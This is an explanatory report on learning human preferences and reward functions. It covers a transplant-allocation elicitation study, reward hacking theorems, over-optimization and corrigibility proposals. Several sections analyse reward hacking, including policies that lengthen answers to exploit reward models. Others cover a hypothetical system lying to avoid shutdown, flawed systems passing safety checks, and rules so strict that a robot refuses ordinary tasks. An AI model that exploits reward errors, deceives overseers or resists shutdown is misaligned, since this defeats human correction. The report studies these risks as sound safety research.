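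Twenty-six people finished the questions. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so they may not represent the public or transplant patients. The number of questions per person averaged about 40 and ranged from 17 to 74.

Each participant then answered ten more random questions, which the researchers used to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". Agreement rises to 91.2% if we allow errors of up to 0.1 in the difference between two options' utilities.

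These results suggest that the linear model is useful but not exact. If people had linear utilities and never made mistakes, the algorithm's guaranteed accuracy of 0.05 would keep the error in any comparison below about 0.07. All answers should then have agreed with the model within a tolerance of 0.1, but about one in eleven did not. Some of these answers may be mistakes, and others may reflect preferences that no weighted sum can describe. Asking the same questions twice would help tell the two apart.

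The researchers also tested whether language models could predict answers better than the linear utilities, using the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing. The linear utilities predicted 82.3% of these people's test answers. Language models given a participant's earlier answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%, and at most 79.2% when also given the learned weights.

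This is weak evidence for the linear family. With ten test answers from each of 13 people, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130. Someone's answers may also follow a non-linear pattern that a language model fails to find.

### What a score of 0.95 measures

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy on records from January to March 2019 to maximize the resulting utility. They then tested the policy in a simulation of the following nine months. The table compares it with the current US policy and with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The last column shows the best allocation possible if the future were known.

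| Objective | Average weight | Current | Greedy | New | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poorer communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
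| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best utility | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy's score of 0.95 is its elicited utility divided by the best achievable elicited utility, so it measures planning loss, including the unavoidable loss from not knowing the future. It doesn't measure approximation loss, because the calculation doesn't use people's true utilities. Similarly, a system that settles on u3 and follows plan C scores a perfect 1.00 (6 out of a possible 6), even though the person with utility t loses 25.

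The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to every utility would change no decision, but it would raise the current policy's score from 0.66 to 0.89. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves. The best policy in hindsight improves on the current policy by 0.158. The new policy achieves 84% of that improvement, and the greedy policy achieves 77%.

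The best argument for the new policy hardly depends on the weights. The new policy does better than the current one on every objective except distance, so anyone who thinks these gains are worth an extra 121 miles per heart should prefer it, even if their utility function isn't linear. But this argument, too, covers only the six objectives that participants saw. If the new policy increased regional differences in waiting times, for example, participants' answers to the test questions could not have shown that they minded.

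### Rules that no weighted sum can express

People's preferences may be less linear when they choose between individual patients. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies choices about who should receive a kidney. It draws on interviews in which some people said they considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others simply counted how many features favoured each patient.

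Cousins and colleagues' model transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and adds up the results. It also lets one feature change how much another counts. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two. A weighted sum of the original features can't represent either pattern.

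Yet weighted sums predicted real people's choices almost as well as the more flexible model did.

| Decision-makers | Weighted sum | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, first study | 90% | 90% |
| 40 people, second study | 89% | 90% |
| 5 simulated users of such rules | 85% | 89% |

Even for the participant just described, the weighted sum scored 76% and the flexible model 78%. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a family has the right form.

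A utility function of the wrong form can still lead to bad choices in unusual cases. Suppose someone gives a patient 10 points for having any dependents and 1 point for each year of life gained. A linear model might replace the 10 points with 4 points per dependent, which works tolerably well if most patients have no more than two. But suppose one patient has one dependent and would gain 15 years, while another has five dependents and would gain 5 years. The person's own scores are 25 and 15, but the linear model's are 19 and 25. Following the linear model would therefore mean choosing the second patient and losing 10 points on the person's own scale.

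Some preference rules don't correspond to any utility function. Suppose three patients score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three features. Someone who prefers whichever patient is ahead on more features will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Adding more utility functions to the family can't capture this cycle.

Whether an AI system should copy such rules is also debatable. Cousins and colleagues argue that people are more likely to trust a system that reasons as they do, especially in moral decisions with no agreed right answer. But a person may ignore the number of dependents just to save effort, and on reflection agree that four children matter more than one. In that case, a model that copies the shortcut could be further from the person's real preferences than a weighted sum would be.

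### Enlarging the family

Milli and colleagues' results suggest including more features than seem necessary, since a robot can learn to ignore an irrelevant feature but can't learn about a missing one. Designers can also expand the family by giving each feature its own curve instead of a single weight, as Cousins and colleagues do. This allows for thresholds and diminishing returns without admitting every possible utility function.

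People's patience limits how far the family can be enlarged. Describing each of the six transplant objectives by its value at five levels requires 23 free parameters, compared with five for a weighted sum. If the number of questions rose in proportion, the average participant would have to answer about 180 instead of 40. Almost half of the people who started the shorter version did not finish it.

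A larger family can reduce approximation loss, but it can also make any remaining misfit harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive family is more likely to contain a candidate that fits any particular piece of behaviour. The robot then needs many varied examples before it can tell that no single candidate fits them all.

### Allowing "none of these"

Another option is to let the system conclude that every candidate is wrong. The "too close to call" button in the transplant study only lets people express indifference, so it can't support that conclusion. In the opening example, an answer of indifference led the system to u3 and plan C. A separate button could let people report that a question leaves out something important.

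The system can also assign some probability to no candidate being right. Suppose it starts with 30% for each of u1, u2 and u3 and 10% for "none of these". It assumes that people answer correctly 90% of the time if a candidate is right, and that either answer is equally likely if none is. When the person with utility t prefers A to C and B to C, the probability of "none of these" rises to 30%. If they give the same two answers to reworded questions, it rises to 56%.

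However, "none of these" doesn't assign a value to any plan, so the system needs a fallback. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask for clarification, while one that only receives occasional corrections could ignore them. Milli and colleagues' robot goes back to obeying orders. The right choice depends on what the system is already doing. If it has begun to carry out plan C, ignoring the person's objections is the worst of these options.

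A simple safeguard is to show people the chosen plan before carrying it out. The person with utility t would reject plan C if they could see that it exposes their medical records, whatever the system had concluded from their earlier answers. But a summary that covers only the features used by the family would leave that out.

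## How unrestricted reward functions behave differently

Designers can also avoid choosing a family. In standard RLHF, a large neural network learns the reward function from comparisons, and such a network can approximate almost any rule for scoring responses. This makes η small in the bound 2(η + ε) + ω, because some setting of the network's parameters comes close to almost anyone's preferences. But training has to find that setting from the comparisons alone, so ε can be very large.

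### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the data are unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we give each situation s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Each situation's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with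 the same discount, so everything cancels except the number for the starting situation. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Other gaps matter more. Someone who always acts optimally shows which action is best, but not how much worse the others are. Noise-free comparisons reveal only a ranking, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, as in the umbrella example. Choices between gambles would provide enough information to find it.

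A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that is dry half the time and muddy half the time. The person's true reward is 4 for a dry path and −2 for a muddy one, so the shortcut is worth 1 on average. A learned reward of −10 for dry and 12 for muddy has the same average, so the person's choices can't expose the error. If new drainage keeps the path dry 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 3.4 to the person but −7.8 under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the next situation change, a reward function can fit the person's choices perfectly in the old environment and have any average value in the new one.

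Restricting the reward function to a small family can close this gap. If the designer fixes the dry path's reward at 4 and infers only the muddy path's, an average of 1 implies that the muddy path's reward is −2. Even if the designer mistakenly fixed the dry path's reward at 3, the estimated value of the new shortcut would be 2.6, much closer to the true 3.4 than −7.8 is. Observing the person in both environments also closes the gap, because only rewards of 4 and −2 fit both averages.

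### Mistakes and preferences look alike

This report has so far assumed that the system's model of the person's behaviour is correct. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

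Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy gambling, may want money and misjudge the odds, or may want to lose money and have chosen an effective way to do it. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

The possible regret is therefore very large. If R is the reward function for which the best and worst policies differ most in value, and D is that difference, then any policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to D. This is because regret under R measures how far the policy falls below the best one, and regret under −R measures how far it rises above the worst. At least one of the two regrets is D/2 or more, and behaviour alone can't rule out either function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017).

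Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify their goals. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's biases as well as their goals. It's simpler to describe only the behaviour, by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and assuming a trivial planner, such as one that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the true explanation also gives one that is about as simple but has the opposite goals. These arguments are partly informal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

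Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs assumptions that it can't get from observation. Restricting the reward function to a small family is one such assumption. If designers are confident that helpfulness is good and allow only non-negative weights, they rule out the reversed reward function. But a planner that ignores rewards is still compatible with every reward function left in the family, so the system also needs a model of how people make mistakes, such as the Bradley–Terry model.

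### People who are still learning what they like

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover their own preferences, such as a film viewer trying out different genres. How much the observer can learn depends on how that person learns.

Suppose we know only that the viewer's average regret per choice falls to zero over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always recommends the viewer's previous choice loses at most 1 more in total than the viewer does. But the observer can't learn the rest of the viewer's preferences. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike everything else or like all genres equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so the average error in the estimated rewards need not shrink. If thrillers become unavailable, the observer has no basis for suggesting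 an alternative.

The second kind of viewer chooses each genre with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), and the viewer's estimates approach the truth. The observer can infer the rewards from how often the viewer picks each genre, as with noisy comparisons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero if the viewer learns fast enough and keeps choosing every genre some of the time. The observer also has to know β.

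Knowing only what someone likes best is less of a problem when the family of utility functions is small. In the earlier three-plan example, if u1, u2 and u3 are the only candidates, a person's favourite plan identifies their whole utility function.

### When a better score means a worse result

Reward hacking occurs when a system optimizes an imperfect reward function and performs poorly on the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is impossible. It calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

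In one example, a robot cleans some of three rooms and scores 1 for each room it cleans. But to the owner, cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. The table also shows the case where the kitchen is worth 3, and includes a randomized policy.

| Policy | Robot's score | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
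| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, plus the bedroom 10% of the time | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

If the kitchen is worth 2 and the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, the score is safe. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three more than any two, so a higher score never means a lower true value. If the kitchen is worth 3, switching from the kitchen to the other two rooms doubles the score but lowers the true value. If the robot can act at random, the score is unsafe even when the kitchen is worth 2, because the last policy scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth much less.

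Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all policies that may use chance, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the functions rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. For systems that can pick a policy at random before they start, the proof resembles the standard gamble:

1. Suppose that the pair is unhackable and neither function is trivial. Then some policy is best under both functions and another is worst under both.
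2. For any other policy P, find the gamble between the best and worst policies that is exactly as good as P. Suppose this takes a 60% chance of the best policy under the first function and 20% under the second.
3. A gamble with a 40% chance is then worse than P under the first function and better under the second, so the pair is hackable after all.
4. The two functions must therefore agree on these odds for every policy, which means that they rank all policies identically.

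The theorem also covers stochastic policies. It still holds if we consider only policies whose expected imperfect reward is within a small margin of the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

If a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, there is always a safe pair of reward functions that is neither trivial nor identical in its rankings. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward function until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies tie, which does not count as hacking. When the kitchen is worth 2, the robot's score is likewise safe because it leaves out differences between rooms without reversing any order.

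This is a reason to restrict policies as well as rewards. A reward function chosen from a small family can still be hacked. Unless it ranks all policies correctly, some change of policy raises its score and lowers the true value, just as with a neural network. A portfolio of five policies has only ten pairs, which people can compare directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to just two policies, the one that is best under the learned reward and an existing reference policy. The pair is safe if the new policy's true value is at least as high as the reference policy's.

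But a finite set makes safety possible without guaranteeing it, as the example of the robot with the valuable kitchen shows. A portfolio can also lose its safety if the system mixes its policies at random or switches between them at each step, because this creates new policies that nobody has compared.

The definition is very strict. If the kitchen were worth 2.51, the pair would count as hackable even among fixed sets of rooms, although the owner would lose only 0.01 in value by switching to the other two rooms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that almost no useful reward function can pass such a test, and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. Regret bounds are more informative here because they limit how much value the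 owner can lose from a wrong ranking.

### Low average error can hide a large regret

The bound on regret requires a single limit on error that holds for every outcome. Training a reward model gives only a low average error on responses like those in its training data. This difference matters because optimization selects the highest-scoring responses, including any that score highly by mistake.

Suppose a language model gives an awful response once in 10,000 tries. The response's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The other responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The mean squared error is then 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

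| Responses drawn | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls sharply as the awful response becomes almost certain to be in the sample.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that no method can avoid this problem completely. Let e be the typical error on the original model's responses, and let C measure how rare the best policy's responses are in the original model. If the best policy always gives a response that the original model gives once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000. No method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √C × e. With e = 0.01, this bound is 0.25 for that rare response, but only 0.01 for one that the original model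 gives once in 16 tries. A reward model that is good enough for small changes in behaviour can therefore be dangerous for large ones.

For best-of-N, the part of their regret bound that comes from reward model errors grows in proportion to √N × e, and they construct problems in which the regret grows this fast, up to logarithmic factors. Their alternative limits how much the system can multiply any response's original probability. In the example above, a limit of 100 would keep the probability of the awful response at or below 1%, however many responses the system drew. With the right limit, the regret stays within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's did not fall.

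With a small family of reward functions, we can limit the error on every possible response. If the true reward is a weighted sum and every learned weight is within δ of its true value, the regret is at most 2δR, by the earlier bound, even for responses unlike any in the data. A neural network could score a million responses correctly, and its error on the next one could still be arbitrarily large unless we assume something about how it generalizes.

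This advantage has two conditions. First, the data must cover every direction in which the weights could be wrong. In the four-action problem that Zhu and colleagues construct, the reward is linear, but standard RLHF still fails because the data cover some actions too thinly. With a few known features, however, the system can calculate which differences the data cover worst and ask about those next.

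The second condition is that the family has the right form. If the awful response scores well on every listed feature, a linear reward makes the same mistake as the network in the example.

### How far a learned reward can be trusted

The rise and fall in the table is known as over-optimization. Gao and colleagues (2023) measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and training other reward models on its judgments. They found that the gold reward rises with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the original model, then levels off or falls. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 8.

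In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to tell apart. The pattern also held with enough added noise to reverse a third of the answers.

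Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement over the original model:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has this form because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above average. Similarly, a divergence of K roughly allows choosing the best of e^K draws. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because beyond that the policy moves further from the original model without reliable evidence that it is improving.

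The theory assumes the extreme case of an unrestricted reward function, in which the rewards of different responses are unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. With linear utility, about 25 well-chosen, reliable answers can determine six weights, which in turn determine the reward of every response. Neural networks fall between these cases because they generalize to new prompts, but the measured peaks still followed the pattern predicted for the extreme case.

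Results in practice may be somewhat worse than these. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't see, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a new policy. The gold model may also be easier for another language model to imitate than people are.

Developers usually check a reward model by how often it picks the better of two responses, but this can be a poor guide to what happens in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. It also measured how often a correct choice came with unsound reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points.

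| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate. When the same language model was trained with each, the reward rose steadily. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on separate tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A comparison of two reward models can't prove that unsound reasons caused the collapse. But in the same study, policies trained with reward models that had been taught to give sound reasons did consistently better, which makes this explanation more plausible.

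Some accuracy tests for reward models predict the quality of the trained policy better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Accuracy is an imperfect predictor partly because it counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in training or even help. Measures that account for this usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

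Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps, because people can then judge the responses that the reward model has started to favor. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model this way slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### What flexible rewards can express

Despite these problems, a flexible reward function can learn things its designers never thought to list. For example, if the comparisons include plans that expose medical records, as plan C did, a network can learn to penalize such plans. It can also learn thresholds, exceptions and interactions between features without anyone specifying their form.

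The hackability theorem supports this argument too. A reward function for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will almost always conflict somewhere with a person's broader values. Skalse and colleagues therefore argue that reward functions must capture those broader values or risk being hacked. They add that this may be too hard, and suggest alternatives such as imitating people or optimizing within constraints.

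Making a reward network larger can also remove some of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes when training the same language model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the language model's answers stayed much more stable in length, and it did about 3% better on a mathematics test.

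Designers can also combine flexibility with some restriction, as they do in low-rank reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of plausible reward functions that correlate well enough with the true one. This resembles the worst-case methods for short lists of candidates, but the set is far larger and nobody has to write out its members. The designer still has to decide how much correlation to require. Requiring less protects against more kinds of error but makes the policy more cautious.

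## Proposals to align AI with a small agreed set of objectives

The arguments for a small family have so far concerned how much questioning one person will tolerate and how long the system takes to compute. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds that if many people and AI systems must agree about every objective, each extra objective requires more communication. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and asks which "small, consensus-worthy utility families" would make AI systems safe with high probability.

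### Agreement as an exchange of messages

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and may start from different prior probabilities, so they expect different scores. They announce their estimates and learn from each other's. They agree once every pair's estimates for every objective are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

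For example, suppose an assistant is about to forward a file, and a privacy objective scores forwarding it 1 if the file is harmless and 0 if it contains medical records. The user trusts the sender and expects a score of 0.9. The assistant has noticed a hospital's name in the file and expects 0.3. When the user hears this, they infer that the assistant has seen something worrying and lower their own estimate.

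Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior but keeps the objectives fixed and the same for everyone. The agents disagree only about how the world will score on those objectives, so the model doesn't directly cover people who disagree about which objectives matter.

### What the bounds say

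Nayebi proves that for some objectives, information and priors, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The bound has much the same form as the minimum number of questions for finding one person's weights, but the N² term makes it rise quickly with the number of agents.

Agreement is always possible with O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where D is the number of states each objective scores.

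1. The agents pass messages along a fixed route. As long as some of them disagree, at least one agent learns something new in every round of about N messages.
2. Learning something new means telling apart states that the agent could not tell apart before. Each agent can do this fewer than D times, so the whole group needs at most about N²D messages to reach beliefs that fit a common prior.
3. After that, each estimate moves like a random walk with steps of about ε. It has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't keep moving for much longer than 1/ε² steps. The other factors make sure that all pairs agree on all objectives.

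The number of states matters only in step 2, and it does not affect agents who share a prior from the start. Without a shared prior, the work required can be very large, since thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states. Nayebi proves that, for one class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the minimum work also grows in proportion to D.

Agents with limited computing power do worse. Nayebi constructs cases in which agents that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples need about e^D samples, where D is the number of states, and concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. But these cases are extreme, because the agents' priors differ by only about e^(−D), which is 4 × 10^(−44) for 100 states. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference changes an expected score by at most the same amount, and the agents could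 nearly agree without discovering it. If the difference were 1 in 100, about a hundred samples would be enough.

The construction therefore shows that sampling can miss a rare state, but it doesn't show that a system will exploit one. Rare states can still matter because optimization can make them common, as in the best-of-N example, so Nayebi's advice to concentrate testing on the most dangerous situations is sensible.

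Nayebi also calculates that two such agents with a single objective, a shared prior and a tolerance of 0.5 could need so many steps that the number has about 19 trillion digits. This figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not show that agreement requires that many steps.

### Does it follow that the list should be short?

The lower bound grows linearly with the number of objectives, M. With ten agents and an ε of 0.01, five objectives need about 3,300 bits, ignoring constant factors, and a thousand objectives need about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. The number of agents matters more. If a million people had to agree on five objectives, the minimum would be about 4 megabytes per person.

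The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does. Nayebi's example has a separate objective for each state, which would mean about a billion objectives for thirty yes-or-no features. This is like a flat utility function, and few people would propose writing down human values in that form. Writing them as a sum of small terms avoids the problem. The bound is a good reason to look for structure in people's values, but a weak reason to prefer five objectives to fifty.

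The lower bound is also a worst-case result, so typical cases may not be hard. Agents who start with the same information and priors, for example, agree without exchanging any messages. It is also uncertain how much communication the hardest cases need. For ten agents, five objectives and values of 0.1 for ε and δ, the lower bound is about 1,700 bits, while the second term of the upper bound is 12.5 trillion messages. That term grows with the cube of the number of objectives, so long lists could need much more communication than the lower bound.

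The main gap in the argument is that the bounds measure how hard it is to agree on an objective, but not the harm from leaving one out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results show that this harm can be unlimited. A short list is therefore safe only if people can later add what it omits, which may be why Nayebi's preferred list aims to keep people in control. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi recommended either small lists for particular settings, such as coding, or a small list that almost everyone accepts, such as one that preserves human control.

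### Five utility functions in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a list of the second kind. A corrigible system does not resist correction. Soares and colleagues (2015) require such a system to shut down when asked, neither prevent nor provoke its own shutdown, pass these properties on to any systems it creates, and otherwise do its job.

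Nayebi starts with a one-round game in which the system has three options. It can act immediately, which disables its off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the system off. Five utility functions score the result. The example weights below meet Nayebi's conditions.

| Utility function | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 34 |
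| Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the system says is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in a list of other measures, from 0 to −1 | 21 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

The system maximizes a weighted sum of scores. Nayebi calls the ranking of these scores lexicographic because a lower-ranked score matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. Because every score is bounded, a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights has the same effect in this game.

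Waiting always gives the system a higher utility than acting without waiting. It raises the deference score by 2, which adds 68. At worst, it also lowers truthfulness by 2, caution by 1 and task usefulness by 2, which subtracts 44 + 21 + 2 = 67. Similarly, replacing a lie with the truth adds 44 and subtracts at most 23. Avoiding a side effect of 0.1 adds 2.1 and subtracts at most 2. Ruling out smaller side effects requires a larger weight on caution. For side effects of 0.001, that weight would have to be over 2,000 times the weight on the task.

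This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since the system waits because waiting earns the largest reward. A weighted sum with fixed weights is still a single reward function. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can guarantee corrigibility across a certain class of environments. In those environments, shutdown earns nothing and tampering with the reward earns more than any honest action, whereas the one-round game rewards deference directly and offers no way to tamper.

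Waiting for a person's approval does not guarantee a good result. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible system still does harm. Nayebi proves that the expected task utility is not negative if the person switches the system off whenever they expect that to be better, and if immediate shutdown is not itself harmful on average. The first condition is hard to meet for someone who has to approve thousands of actions.

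Nayebi describes the framework as the first implementable one with guarantees over many steps and under incomplete information. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) contains an earlier proof of corrigibility. It presents a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile environments.

### Learned functions and longer tasks

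In practice, a system would have to learn the five functions. Nayebi suggests, for example, checking truthfulness against retrieved documents and using an ordinary RLHF reward for the task. A second theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or causes a side effect. With the example weights, this limit is about 11 times the total error, which is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility. A total error of 0.001 gives a limit of 1.1%.

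The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

Longer tasks create a further problem, because a violation now can lead to rewards later. Suppose a lie would persuade the person not to switch the system off. Lying reduces the system's utility by 44, but the system gains 34 for deference in each extra round it waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, two extra rounds are worth about 58, so the system gets more utility by lying.

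Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes such cases by requiring very heavy discounting. The paper puts the limit on the discount factor at no more than 1/3, but the theorem's conditions require a factor below 1/9, so each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. The factor must be this low because the safety margin for caution is smaller than the weight on caution, while the five weighted terms together can reach more than four times that weight. Even with this discounting, the upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each round, and over ten rounds it multiplies the error by more than 400 million. Nayebi says that clipping rewards would allow less discounting, but the theorem doesn't cover clipping.

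The theorem's guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is almost vacuous, because it applies only if the worst expected task utility without a safety failure equals the highest possible utility, and in that case the permitted error is zero. A more promising approach may be to apply the safety functions one round at a time, with no credit for what happens later, so that the system would gain nothing by lying to stay switched on.

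Nayebi also considers systems that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide for every system whether it will ever misbehave, because that would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but under the test in Nayebi's proof, systems pass as safe if their estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter, so a system that breaks the rules 10% of the time would usually pass.

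Strict priorities can also make a system useless. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports giving shutdown instructions priority over other tasks, but warns that a robot with "don't kill" as its top rule might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests applying constraints such as privacy and consent only where they are relevant, and treating style and brevity as ordinary preferences. That would make the system more useful, but someone would then have to decide which constraints apply in each situation.

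### Are simplified preferences enough?

Stuart Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, argues that a system needs some human preferences even to be cautious or corrigible. An AI system might have four possible outputs, three that turn on a coloured light and one that starts a nuclear war. Starting the war is obviously a high-impact action, but under a utility function that treats a yellow light as an unimaginable catastrophe, it has less impact than turning on the yellow light. Such a utility function is absurd, but a purely formal definition of impact gives no grounds for excluding it.

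Every action changes something irreversibly, even if only the air currents in a room. A cautious robot therefore has to represent a simplified part of human preferences, such as that people care about vases and not about air currents.

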